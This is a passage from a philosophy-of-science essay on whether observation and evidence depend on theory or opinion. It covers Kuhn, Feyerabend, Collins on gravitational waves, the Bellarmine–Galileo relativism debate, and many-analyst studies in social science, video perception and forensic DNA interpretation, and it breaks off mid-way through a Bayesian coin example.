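People's knowledge often does not change how things look to them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other. One line looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used such illusions to argue that much of perception is unaffected by what the perceiver believes. The sun also still looks as if it is rising, even though almost everyone now agrees with Kepler that the Earth moves.

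Training can change what people see more than belief can. Thomas Kuhn describes people who wore goggles that turned everything upside down. They were disoriented at first, but after a while the world looked the right way up again. In another experiment, people were shown playing cards that included impossible ones, such as a black five of hearts, and saw only ordinary cards. After enough exposure to the odd cards, they could recognise them at first sight. Kuhn admitted that such experiments don't show that careful scientific observation works the same way. They also concern training rather than theory, and scientists with rival theories have often had much the same training.

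Theories clearly affect descriptions. Hanson quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem on a laboratory visitor who sees an iron bar swinging and a mirror on it throwing a band of light onto a scale. The experimenter says he is measuring the electrical resistance of some spools of wire, which the visitor would need a course in electricity to understand. But the experimenter can also describe the bar, the mirror and the light, so they do share a description.

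Theories also affect what people notice, and the history of astronomy provides a good example.

### Kuhn's paradigms

Kuhn (1962) extended Hanson's idea to whole scientific communities in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. A paradigm, in his sense, is roughly the set of theories, methods and model achievements that guides a community's research. He thought that when one paradigm replaces another, we may want to say that scientists "are responding to a different world".

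Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers saw a star at least seventeen times where Uranus must have been. One of the best of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 without noticing that it moved. In 1781 William Herschel, using a better telescope, noticed that it looked like a small disc, which is unusual for a star. After observing it further, he found that it moved and announced a new comet. Astronomers decided that it was probably a planet only after failing for several months to fit its motion to a comet's orbit. Kuhn suggests that this prepared them to find more planets. In the first half of the nineteenth century, they identified twenty asteroids with standard instruments.

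The case shows that expectations affect what people notice, but it doesn't show that the earlier astronomers had different data. They had recorded a point of light at certain positions, and later astronomers could recognise Uranus in those records because both groups understood the positions in the same way. Expecting the object to be a comet also didn't make it move like one.

Kuhn's other well-known example is a heavy stone swinging on a string. Followers of Aristotle saw a body struggling to fall to its natural resting place, while Galileo saw a pendulum, which almost repeats the same motion again and again. Longino thinks that a difference in background beliefs explains this better. For someone who believes that heavy things seek the centre of the earth, the important fact is where the stone comes to rest. Galileo had learned a theory that already covered vibrating strings, so the repetition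 mattered more to him. Longino adds that if the two sides had no common object, Kuhn couldn't say that they disagreed.

Kuhn recognised that scientists rarely report any change of vision. A convert to Copernicanism says that he once took the moon for a planet and was mistaken, not that the moon used to be a planet and is now a satellite. Kuhn thought this way of speaking usually hides a change in how the convert sees, and that historians should look for indirect signs of it. But the convert's own account is simpler, and it explains why he changed his mind. Richard Kirwan, a chemist who published a book defending phlogiston in 1787, abandoned the theory within a few years. If people could see only what their theories allowed, it would be hard to understand how evidence ever persuaded a theory's defenders to give it up.

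### Retreating to a description both sides accept

Paul Feyerabend argued, more radically, that observation reports get their meaning from theories, so when two theories are different enough, their supporters may not share a single observation statement. No experiment could then decide between the theories.

Norton replies that the rivals can "wind back" to an earlier stage of the observation, which they can describe without using either theory. In 1851, for example, Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in flowing water. In still water, light travels at c/n, where c is its speed in empty space and n is the refractive index of water, about 1.33. When the water flowed at speed v in the same direction as the light, Fizeau found that the light travelled at

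c/n + v(1 − 1/n²)

The light therefore gained a little under half the speed of the water. Believers in the ether explained this by saying that the water partly dragged the ether along. In Einstein's theory, the same result follows from the rule for combining velocities when the water moves much slower than light. But experimenters can make the measurements without choosing between these theories. They calculate the speed of the water from the volume that flows through in a given time, and the speed of the light from the movement of a pattern of bright and dark bands.

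Observers who share a description of the data may still disagree about how to explain it. In 1926 Dayton Miller repeated Michelson and Morley's experiment and reported that he had detected the ether. Both sides could agree that the interference bands shifted with the time of day, and that a genuine effect would count against Einstein. They disagreed about the cause of the shift, which Einstein suspected was differences in temperature across the apparatus.

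Norton concedes that people will probably never have a language free of all theory, and that the records they would need sometimes no longer exist. But scientists with rival theories need only a description that is neutral between those theories, which is much easier to find. Feyerabend's argument wrongly treats all theory as one unit, as if scientists who disagreed about the ether must also disagree about buckets and clocks.

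The most defensible version of theory-ladenness is therefore that theories influence what people look for, notice and write down, so two observers may gather different evidence from the same scene. Theories also supply many of the words used to report that evidence, but rivals can usually find other words. There is little reason to think that accepting a new theory changes a careful observer's experience enough to leave the two sides without common data.

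Hanson's microbiologists could retreat in the same way, by agreeing that there is a dark clot on the slide. They would still disagree about whether staining reveals organs or creates clots, and looking harder at the slide wouldn't settle the question.

### When an instrument depends on the theory

This problem is worse when a test of a theory relies on that theory. Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, discuss Allan Franklin's example of using a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands, so the test seems circular. The solution is to check the mercury thermometer against one of a different kind.

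Doboszewski and Elder think that nearly all measurement relies on theory, and that this is usually harmless. It is a problem if the theoretical assumptions make an unwelcome result impossible or very unlikely, whether or not those assumptions are true, and it may be a problem if there is no independent check. For example, Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in fixed units when he measured the electron's charge, but his experiment could still have shown that it doesn't.

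Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied physicists since the 1970s, thinks that independent checks can't settle a dispute by themselves. He had earlier studied scientists trying to build a type of laser from published instructions. Success was easy to recognise because the beam made concrete smoke. In Times Higher Education's *My Eureka Moment*, he recalls his alarm on realising that a gravitational-wave detector had no equivalent test, because nobody knew whether a good one should detect anything.

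Gravitational waves are ripples in space predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) summarises a difficulty in testing for them that he calls the experimenters' regress. Scientists need a good detector to find out whether there are waves to detect. Building one takes skills that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign of success is that the detector gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether there are waves, so people who disagree about the waves can disagree indefinitely about whose experiments were any good.

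### Weber's detections

Joseph Weber claimed in the late 1960s to have detected gravitational waves. He used large aluminium bars, which a passing wave would disturb slightly, and looked for moments when two widely separated bars responded together. He found about a thousand times as many signals as calculations from Einstein's theory suggested.

Six other groups looked for the waves and found none. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, argues that their results were much more credible than Weber's. The groups exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's work. Weber's critics also analysed their own data with his preferred method and still found nothing. They put pulses of known energy into their bars and showed that they could detect the pulses. Weber's method missed such pulses, even when his critics used it. By 1975 physicists had reached a consensus against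 him, though he defended his claim until he died in 2000.

In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins replies that the pulses need not have ended the argument, because Weber could have denied that they affect a bar in the way gravitational waves do. He claims that the negative results weren't enough to end it, and that certain scientists also had to work to get everyone to agree about which experiments were competent. He doesn't think Weber's critics were irrational.

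Collins is right that Weber could have kept objecting, but each objection would have given his critics something new to test. For example, Weber suggested that a bar might store energy that a weak wave could release, making the signal much larger. Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this by sending undetectably small pulses into their own bar for two months, and none became detectable. They also sent in five equal pulses in a row. If the bar had been releasing stored energy, the first should have produced a bigger response than the last, but there was no significant difference.

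Some of the evidence against Weber didn't depend on what a gravitational-wave detector ought to find. He admitted to a programming error that had produced false signals. He also once reported simultaneous signals from two detectors whose data had actually been recorded four hours apart. A method that finds matches in such data is unreliable, whatever one believes about gravitational waves. The regress applies to scientists who can judge a detector only by whether it finds the disputed waves, but Weber's critics could also judge his work by these errors.

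In September 2015 a far more sensitive pair of instruments, in Washington State and Louisiana, recorded matching signals from two colliding black holes. In an analysis Norton quotes, the physicists calculated that the probability of noise producing so strong a match during the period they studied was less than 2 in a million. Doboszewski and Elder think independent checks make the theory-ladenness of the detection fairly harmless. They worry more about the next step, in which physicists use simulations based on relativity to work out the properties of the black holes, and also use these observations to test relativity.

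Collins heard about the signal on a Monday evening and, like most of the physicists, assumed it was a false alarm. By Thursday morning he had decided it was "the real thing". He still thinks that when sociologists explain why scientists accept a result, they shouldn't give its truth as the reason. In his early work he thought such research could show that the physical world is a social construct. He now says he could show only that data aren't decisive in the short term as long as some scientists are prepared to dispute them.

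### Relativism about evidence

Other sociologists, Barry Barnes and David Bloor in Edinburgh, drew a stronger conclusion. They wrote in 1982 that there are no "context-free or super-cultural norms of rationality". On their view, standards of evidence have only the authority that some community gives them. In *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, Kusch separates this claim from their method of explaining true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes.

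A sociologist can explain a correct belief and a mistaken one by the same training without supposing that the two beliefs are equally good. For example, a doctor who correctly identifies Koplik spots and a doctor who mistakes specks of milk for them may both be relying on what they learned from the same textbook.

Relativists have a better argument when people disagree about what kinds of thing can be evidence. Richard Rorty's example was the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine over whether the earth moves. Bellarmine cited the Bible, in which Solomon describes the sun as rising, setting and hurrying back to where it rises. Modern readers do not count this as evidence about astronomy. Rorty argued that Bellarmine and Galileo had different "grids" for deciding what could count as evidence about the planets, and that nothing available at the time could show that one grid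 was better. Bellarmine looks unreasonable now because people later separated science sharply from religion.

### Boghossian's reply

Paul Boghossian's *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) contains perhaps the best-known reply. He takes relativists to believe that information justifies a belief only according to some system of principles, and that no system is more correct than the others. Kusch sets out his argument about Bellarmine in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*.

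If Bellarmine's system was a fundamental alternative to Galileo's, it must have included a basic principle that Galileo rejected, presumably that people should believe what the Bible reveals about the heavens. But Bellarmine trusted his eyes to tell him whether the sky was cloudy or the moon half full. Boghossian thinks that relying on observation for some facts about the sky and on scripture for others would have been arbitrary without a further reason. A more charitable reading is that Bellarmine had such a reason, because he thought there was ordinary evidence that the Bible was the word of God. In that case, he and Galileo shared the same basic principles and could have argued about that evidence.

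Boghossian also argues that relativists can't explain what it means to criticise a belief. Suppose a relativist tells Otto that his belief in ghosts is unjustified, and means only that it is unjustified according to the system the relativist accepts. Otto can agree and go on believing in ghosts, because the claim describes the relativist's system and doesn't imply anything about what Otto ought to believe.

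Kusch answers that if relativists have to mention their system whenever they make such a judgement, so do their opponents, who judge by a system too, even if they think it is the only correct one. He also points out that many relativists, including Barnes and Bloor, deny that all systems are equally valid. Kusch's reply is a fair answer to the point about wording, but relativists still have to say whether Otto has made a mistake. If they say he has, they seem to be treating their own standards as more than local custom. Boghossian regards this as the main difficulty, because it is very hard to see how anyone could take a genuinely relativist attitude to the standards they are using.

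### What Bellarmine and Galileo agreed on

Kusch's other objection is historical. Bellarmine's reliance on scripture wasn't arbitrary, because the physics of his day had different laws for the heavens and the earth, and because nobody could then observe the earth moving. (Vanrie and Van Dyck make a related complaint: Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, argue that anti-relativist arguments like Boghossian's distort the ways in which the two men's positions were alike.)

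Galileo also accepted scripture as evidence about nature. Both men believed that the Bible was the word of God and could not be false. Where a claim about nature seemed to contradict it, what they thought people should do depended on whether anyone had demonstrated the claim, meaning roughly that they had proved it by reason:

| Status of the claim | Bellarmine | Galileo |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Read the Bible figuratively | Read the Bible figuratively |
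| Could be demonstrated, but nobody has done so | Reject the claim, except as a useful fiction | Suspend judgement |
| Beyond demonstration | Reject the claim | Reject the claim |

Galileo and Bellarmine also agreed that nobody had yet demonstrated that the earth moves. Galileo thought somebody might, so he wanted the Church to wait. Bellarmine thought the literal reading of Scripture should stand in the meantime, and Kusch says Bellarmine probably believed the question could not be settled by demonstration.

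Kusch concludes that each man had a coherent web of beliefs in which theology, physics and ideas about evidence were inseparable, and that neither could have rationally forced the other to change his mind. This may be true of the arguments they had in 1615, but the history seems to support Boghossian more than Rorty. Both men accepted that a demonstration would override the literal meaning of a passage about nature, so they agreed on one kind of evidence that would settle the matter, if anyone could get it.

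Better evidence arrived in 1729, when James Bradley reported that the stars shift slightly over the course of a year, by an angle that depends on the earth's speed divided by the speed of light. The largest shift is about 20 seconds of arc, or roughly 1/180 of a degree. Bradley's discovery might not have met Bellarmine's standard of demonstration, but it removed one of his reasons for doubt, which was that nobody could observe any effect of the earth's motion. In 1758 the Church dropped its general ban on books teaching that the earth moves, without giving up its belief that the Bible is the word of God. Rorty wrote that it took "three hundred years of rhetoric" to make people so sure that Galileo was right, but it also took better telescopes.

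Philosophers still disagree about what relativism is. In 2026 Boghossian and others published a report on the state of the humanities that criticised relativism. *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux* (Leiter 2026) quotes Boghossian's explanation that they meant only the "very narrow view" that epistemic values are always relative to moral or pragmatic ones. Rorty's example doesn't require that view, because Bellarmine could have had different standards of evidence from Galileo without deriving them from his morals or from what was useful to the Church. Finding that politics influenced the trial also doesn't by itself show that political values determine what the evidence supports.

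### Commitments that evidence may not reach

Some disagreements may go deeper than Bellarmine's and Galileo's. In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that people can doubt and investigate some things only because they don't question others, as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. Someone who tests a chemical in a laboratory doesn't test whether the laboratory existed yesterday. In 1985, Robert Fogelin applied this idea to arguments. He thought people can argue productively when they share enough beliefs and ways of settling questions. In a *deep disagreement*, their basic commitments conflict, and there may be no rational way to resolve it, even if both sides are unbiased and agree about many facts. One of his examples was abortion, where people may agree about how a fetus develops but disagree about whether it is a person.

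In a deep disagreement, people can describe the facts in the same way and still disagree about what could count for or against a claim, which makes it different from theory-ladenness. Kusch takes an example from William Alston, who defended the principle that if God seems to be telling someone something, that person has some reason to believe that God really is doing so. An atheist may ask for proof that such experiences are reliable. Alston replied that nobody can prove that the senses are reliable without relying on them, either.

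Alston's reply shows that the demand for proof is unfair, but sense perception and religious experience still don't have equal standing in an argument between a believer and an atheist. Both people rely on their eyes and ears, but only the believer relies on religious experience. They can therefore use what they both see and hear to test particular religious claims, such as a prediction that the world will end on a certain date. Many religious claims have no observable consequences, and the disagreement about those may be as deep as Fogelin thought.

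It is also hard to tell in advance which commitments evidence can't overturn. One of Wittgenstein's examples of something everyone took for granted was that nobody could get to the moon. He wrote this shortly before his death in 1951, and people first landed on the moon in 1969, the year *On Certainty* was published.

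## How far competent people diverge on the same data

Most of the disagreements discussed so far are historical cases or philosophers' thought experiments. They show that competent people can draw different conclusions from the same data, but not how often this happens or why. Researchers can study both by giving many people the same data and the same question.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) describes a project that reanalysed data from 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 in fields such as psychology, economics and political science. The organisers chose one claim from each study, always a reported effect in a particular direction. At least five analysts independently tested each claim. They had the original paper and data, but analysed the data in whatever way they thought best. Altogether, 457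 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original authors. In another 24% the analyst found no effect or couldn't tell, and in 2% the analyst found the opposite effect.

The analysts agreed much less about the size of the effects. The project measured size with Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ). IQ tests usually have a standard deviation of 15 points, so if one group scores 3 points higher than another on average, d is 0.20. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. A margin of 0.20 is generous, since it is nearly half the median original effect of 0.43.

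All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion on only 34 of the 100 claims, though most of them agreed with it on 80. Unanimity is a demanding standard, because if every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of confirming the original, five independent analysts would all confirm it only about 22% of the time. The actual figure of 34% is higher, presumably because some claims are easier to dispute than others. *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a press release about the project from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, calls the analysts' conclusions "completely different" from the original ones, which is wrong for about three-quarters of them.

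The project has important limits. Five analysts are too few to show the full range of reasonable ways to analyse a dataset. The analysts chose which studies to work on, and reading the original paper may have drawn them towards its methods. The organisers left out studies if they couldn't obtain the data or an attempt to reproduce the published result failed, so the remaining studies may be more reliable than most. Because every original result was statistically significant, the project can't show how often a new analyst would find an effect where the original analysis found none.

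### Why the analysts disagreed

Most of this disagreement seems to be about weight. Nearly all the analysts who departed from the original conclusion thought the data didn't support it well enough, and very few thought the data pointed the other way. (It would help to know how many of the 24% thought there was no effect and how many just couldn't tell, but Aczel and colleagues report them together.)

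Two analysts can reach different conclusions even when they almost agree on how strong the evidence is. By convention, researchers usually report an effect if their estimate is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose two analysts both estimate an effect of 0.20, one with a standard error of 0.10 and the other with 0.11. The ratios are 2.0 and 1.8, so the first analyst reports an effect and the second doesn't.

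In a brain-imaging project that Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published in 2020, seventy teams used the same scans to test nine hypotheses, and no two teams analysed them in the same way. On average, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on a given hypothesis. But teams that reached different conclusions had often produced very similar intermediate maps of brain activity.

Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain much of the divergence. In the 100-study project, analysts who rated their statistical expertise higher differed from the original authors about as often as the others did, though few rated theirs low. Other researchers reviewed some of the reanalyses and didn't find that poor methods caused the divergence. Reviewers may share the analysts' bad habits, so error remains possible, but it is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

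Many of the analysts may have been answering slightly different questions. The clearest example is one of the first projects of this kind, published in 2018, in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency and nine didn't. Only some teams adjusted for things like a player's position.

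Suppose that referees give defenders 6 red cards per 1,000 appearances and forwards 2, whatever their skin colour, and that defenders make up three-quarters of the darker-skinned players and half of the lighter-skinned ones. Darker-skinned players will then get 5 red cards per 1,000 appearances and lighter-skinned players 4. An analyst who compares all the players will find that darker-skinned players get red cards at a 25% higher rate, while one who compares players in the same position will find no difference. Both have calculated correctly but answered different questions, so neither has any reason to reject the other's answer.

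In the real project, the teams couldn't always remove the disagreement by making the question more precise. If the question is whether referees are biased, an analyst has to decide whether a player's position explains the difference in red cards or is a result of prejudice, for example because coaches choose positions by skin colour. That decision depends on a background belief of the kind Longino described, and the data on red cards may not show whether the belief is true.

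Aczel and colleagues also suspect that loosely worded claims leave analysts with too many choices. They cite a project in which 46 teams analysed the same speech recordings and could find evidence for or against a prediction depending on how they measured the sound. In their own project, nearly half of the conclusions from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with fewer than a third of those from observational studies. We would expect this difference if analysts' choices cause much of the divergence, because experimenters have already controlled many of the factors that analysts of observational data must decide how to handle.

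Some choices may also have served the original authors' interests. The average effect was 0.49 in the reanalyses, compared with 0.73 in the original studies. Perhaps the original authors tended to publish whichever analysis gave a larger effect, though the reanalysts may have favored analyses that gave smaller ones.

### Whether people find what they hope to find

If analysts have many reasonable choices, their opinions about a subject could influence which ones they make. Nate Breznau and two colleagues organised a project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Before starting, the researchers had said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed.

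The organisers at first concluded that the researchers' characteristics didn't explain the differences. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, later argued that the earlier analysis had hidden the effect of opinions by holding the teams' methods constant. If researchers who oppose immigration choose methods that give more negative estimates, comparing only teams with the same methods will conceal this.

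In Borjas and Breznau's new analysis, teams that favoured immigration found more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it found more negative ones. Even with adjustment for the teams' disciplines and experience, the difference was large enough to move an estimate from the 16th percentile to the 63rd. Five decisions accounted for about two-thirds of it, including whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by the number arriving each year. Reviewers who didn't know the results also rated both groups' methods lower than those of moderate teams. That suggests poorer judgement, although Borjas and Breznau point out that an unconventional method might be closer to the truth.

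Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reanalysed the same data and found no robust evidence of bias. They say that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the hypothesis. The adjustment for discipline compares teams with similar academic backgrounds, so a team that is alone in its category has no influence on the estimated effect of opinions. When they corrected the categories, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

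Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the criticism requires them to change their conclusions.

Each side had tried many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau had found an effect in 88% of 883 versions, using a fairly lenient standard of significance. According to the commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl found no effect in 81 of 84, and the three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two very similar ones. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because running many versions tests a result only against changes to the choices the analyst decided to vary, and many of the 883 could share the same disputed choice.

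The critics seem to have the better case. Before any adjustment, the average estimates of the two kinds of team were close together, and only nine of the 71 teams counted as opposed to immigration. A result that depends on how one classifies four teams is fragile, even if the original classification was defensible. Opinions may still have influenced the teams, but this project doesn't provide good evidence that they did. The dispute is itself a case of competent people diverging on the same data. They disagree partly about a fact, whether there was a coding error, and partly about which adjustments make sense.

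An older experiment gives better evidence that people judge research by its conclusions. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states changed their laws, and the other compared neighbouring states. The psychologists had invented the results, so they could pair either result with either method. Students on both sides thought the study supporting their own opinion was more convincing and better conducted. They also reported that reading the two studies had strengthened their opinions.

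The students disagreed about how much weight to give the evidence, and up to a point this was reasonable, because a surprising result is a reason to suspect the method that produced it. Suppose two readers think there is a 70% chance that a study is sound. If it is sound, it will give the right answer, and otherwise it is equally likely to give either answer. One reader is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, and the other is 20% confident. They then learn that the study found no deterrent effect. By Bayes's rule, the first reader should now think there is a 48% chance that the study is sound, and the second should think there is a 79% chance.

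However, the result should also make both readers less confident that the death penalty deters murder, moving the first from 80% to 41% and the second from 20% to 4%. If an equally trustworthy study then finds the opposite, both should return to where they started. Doubting unwelcome studies therefore doesn't by itself justify coming away from mixed evidence with a stronger opinion. Kelly has suggested that a stronger opinion could still be reasonable, because people who look harder for flaws in an unwelcome study may find real ones, which gives them evidence that the other side lacks. In that case, the two groups of students no longer had the same evidence, even though they had read the same material.

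Later experiments suggest that opinions strengthen less often than the students' reports implied. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues found strengthening when they asked people how their opinions had changed, but not when they compared opinions measured before and after. More recently, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock randomly varied which studies people read about the death penalty and other subjects. Supporters and opponents both tended to shift their opinions in the direction of the evidence. People seem to give more credit to research they agree with, but that doesn't mean unwelcome evidence usually strengthens their original opinions.

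### A police chase on video

In 2001 police in Georgia tried to stop Victor Harris for driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. He fled, and after several minutes Officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed his car. The crash left Harris paralysed. He sued, and in 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled against him in *Scott v. Harris*, relying heavily on video from the police cars. Eight of the nine justices thought no reasonable jury could watch the video and believe Harris's account. The ninth, John Paul Stevens, thought the same video supported the lower courts, which had sided with Harris.

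Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans, along with a list of facts that both sides accepted. Most viewers agreed with the Court. About 75% thought the danger justified ramming the car, and 74% thought Harris was more to blame than the police for the risk to the public. Viewers were more divided about whether the police should have chased him, and 45% thought the chase wasn't worth the danger.

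The answers varied with people's race, politics and values. To show how these characteristics combine, Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the answers of particular kinds of viewer:

| Predicted share who agree | Wealthy conservative white man, Arizona | Average American | Left-wing white male professor, Vermont | Liberal Black woman, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 93% | 88% | 75% | 67% |
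| Harris was more at fault than the police | 94% | 79% | 47% | 29% |
| The danger justified ramming his car | 87% | 78% | 42% | 36% |

These predictions are for people who have several strong characteristics at once, and most Americans are more mixed. Overall, the characteristics explained only a small part of the variation in people's answers.

The viewers disagreed much more about blame than about danger. The danger is a matter of fact, and the video is fairly direct evidence about it, but fault also depends on what the police ought to do when a speeding driver won't stop. Two people could agree about everything that happened on the road and still answer the second and third questions differently. Much of this divergence therefore comes from asking people for a moral judgement rather than from disagreement about what the video shows.

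Some disagreement about the danger remains. Kahan and colleagues think people tend to see facts in ways that protect their group's beliefs. Viewers may also have relied on different experiences of the police, which would be a difference in background beliefs and not necessarily a mistake. The survey can't separate these explanations well because it didn't vary what the viewers saw or knew.

A second experiment, *They Saw a Protest*, which Kahan and four colleagues published in 2012, was better designed for this. They showed 202 people the same video of a demonstration, telling half that the demonstrators were outside a clinic protesting against abortion, and the other half that they were outside a military recruitment centre protesting against the ban on openly gay soldiers. Viewers disagreed about facts such as whether the demonstrators had blocked or threatened people, and their answers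 depended on whether they sympathised with the supposed cause. Because people got one description or the other at random, differences in their general experience can't easily explain the disagreement. It looks like error, because whether a demonstrator blocked a door doesn't depend on whether the viewer shares his opinions.

Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts* quotes the media scholar Sandra Ristovska, who says that seeing includes "the experiences and ideas that viewers bring to images". Hanson would have agreed. But even in the group in the table most sympathetic to Harris, two-thirds of viewers are predicted to see a deadly risk in his driving, so their ideas hardly changed what they saw.

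### DNA examiners

DNA examiners generally agree when a sample contains plenty of DNA from one person. Mixtures from several people are harder to interpret, because an examiner has to decide which peaks on a chart are genuine and which of them came from the same person.

In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) tested whether other examiners would agree with the DNA analysis from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the rapists had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, but prosecutors couldn't use his testimony without further evidence. The original analysts concluded they could not exclude one of these men as a source of the DNA. Dror and Hampikian gave the same DNA charts to 17 examiners who knew nothing about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four said the result was inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts.

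All 17 examiners worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines, and they averaged nearly nine years' experience. They disagreed about whether the sample counted against the suspect, probably because they interpreted some of the peaks differently. This is striking evidence of inconsistency, although it concerns only one mixture. Dror and Hampikian also suggest that knowing about the case had biased the original analysts. That is possible, but the study didn't include a second group of examiners who were given the same case information, and the original analysts may have read the mixture as they did for the same reasons as the one examiner who agreed with them.

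Nobody could check which of the 17 were right. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Inter-laboratory Variation in Interpretations, Comparisons, and Statistical Analyses of DNA Mixtures* by using eight mixtures whose contributors they knew. They collected 765 responses from 106 participants in 52 laboratories, covering both people who had contributed to a mixture and people who had not. Participants were less accurate when a contributor had supplied only a small share of the DNA. Most of those who wrongly included or excluded someone had also misjudged how many people's DNA was in the mixture. That factual mistake seems to have led them to the wrong conclusion.

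Many laboratories now use software to calculate a likelihood ratio for the claim that the suspect contributed to a DNA mixture. Nearly all earlier studies of mixtures predate this software, as *DNAmix 2021* notes. The software lets researchers measure disagreements about the weight of the evidence exactly, and some are enormous. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* describes an exercise in which people analysed the same mixture with a program called LRmix. Their likelihood ratios ranged from 2,600 to 320 trillion, mainly because they chose different settings, such as the probability that part of a contributor's profile fails to show up.

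People who used another program, STRmix, agreed closely about one sample, according to *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation*. On a different sample, some of them excluded the suspect or called the result inconclusive, and the rest obtained ratios that differed by a factor of up to 400. The practical importance of such differences depends on where the ratios lie, as one can see by starting from a prior of about one in a million that the suspect contributed:

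| Program and sample | Likelihood ratios | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| LRmix | 2,600 to 320 trillion | 0.3% to almost 100% |
| STRmix, first sample | 20,000 to 8 million | 2% to 89% |
| STRmix, second sample | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ | almost 100% in every case |

The choice of analyst could decide the case with the first two samples, but with the last, one participant's ratio could be ten times another's without changing what a jury should believe.

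Some of these settings are legitimate choices in the sense that no rule fixes them exactly. But laboratories can study the probability that part of a profile fails to show up by testing samples from known people. An examiner who picks a poor value for that probability has a worse estimate of a fact, so disagreement about it is mostly a difference in background beliefs that further research could reduce.

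### Why divergence doesn't show that evidence is relative

Frequent disagreement doesn't count strongly against the view that evidence is independent of opinion. Someone who holds this view can explain the disagreement by saying that people make mistakes and that some bodies of evidence are hard to judge. Similarly, ten inaccurate thermometers may give ten different readings of the same bath, but the bath's temperature doesn't depend on the thermometer. If only 34% of the analysts had confirmed the original conclusions, instead of 74%, the reason might just have been that the problems were harder.

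Agreement wouldn't prove that evidence is objective, either. If every analyst had learned the same statistical procedure at university, they would probably have agreed more, even if the procedure was bad. Similarly, two laboratories may agree because they use the same program.

Knowing the right answer helps, but it doesn't completely settle what the evidence supported. A very faint DNA sample can be misleading, so an examiner who wrongly excludes a contributor may still have judged the sample correctly. Over many samples, however, people who judge evidence well should be right more often, and wrong less often when they are confident, so the tests with known contributors are more informative than the single case from Georgia.

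To learn whether evidence depends on who interprets it, researchers would have to remove the ordinary causes of divergence and see how much remained. They could state the question precisely, have the analysts check one another's work for errors, and then ask each analyst to repeat the calculation using the others' assumptions. If the analysts all got the same answer from the same assumptions, they would only have to settle which assumptions were true, like the people who disagreed about how someone had picked Good's crow.

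Repeating the original studies would also help. Aczel and colleagues imagine a claim that one method of analysis supports and another doesn't. If the same result recurs with each new dataset, the two methods are probably measuring different things, and scientists can ask which of those things the claim is about. If the method that supports the claim varies from one dataset to the next, the difference may be mostly noise.

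The best experimental evidence for relativity would be continued disagreement, after all this, between analysts whose methods had proved equally reliable on questions with known answers. Permissivists would expect to find such analysts, but none of these experiments has gone far enough to show whether they exist. The teams in the football project commented on one another's methods before submitting their final results, and they still diverged. But they never had to agree on what they were adjusting for, so some of them may have correctly answered different questions.

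## Whether sharing all the evidence would produce agreement

People who disagree about a small amount of data may just need more of it. Kelly's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common picture of science in which evidence is a neutral arbiter. In this picture, objective people base their opinions on the evidence, so they come to agree as their shared evidence grows.

We can work out mathematically what would happen to people who shared everything they knew, never made a mistake and followed Bayes's rule. We can't test the result directly, because no such people exist. They would sometimes agree, but in other cases more evidence would drive them further apart.

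### How different priors wash out

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted so that it lands heads 70% of the time. One person is 90% confident that it is weighted, and another is only 10% confident. They toss it 100 times and get 70 heads. The likelihood ratio is

(0.7/0.5)⁷⁰ × (0.3/0.5)³⁰ ≈ 3,700

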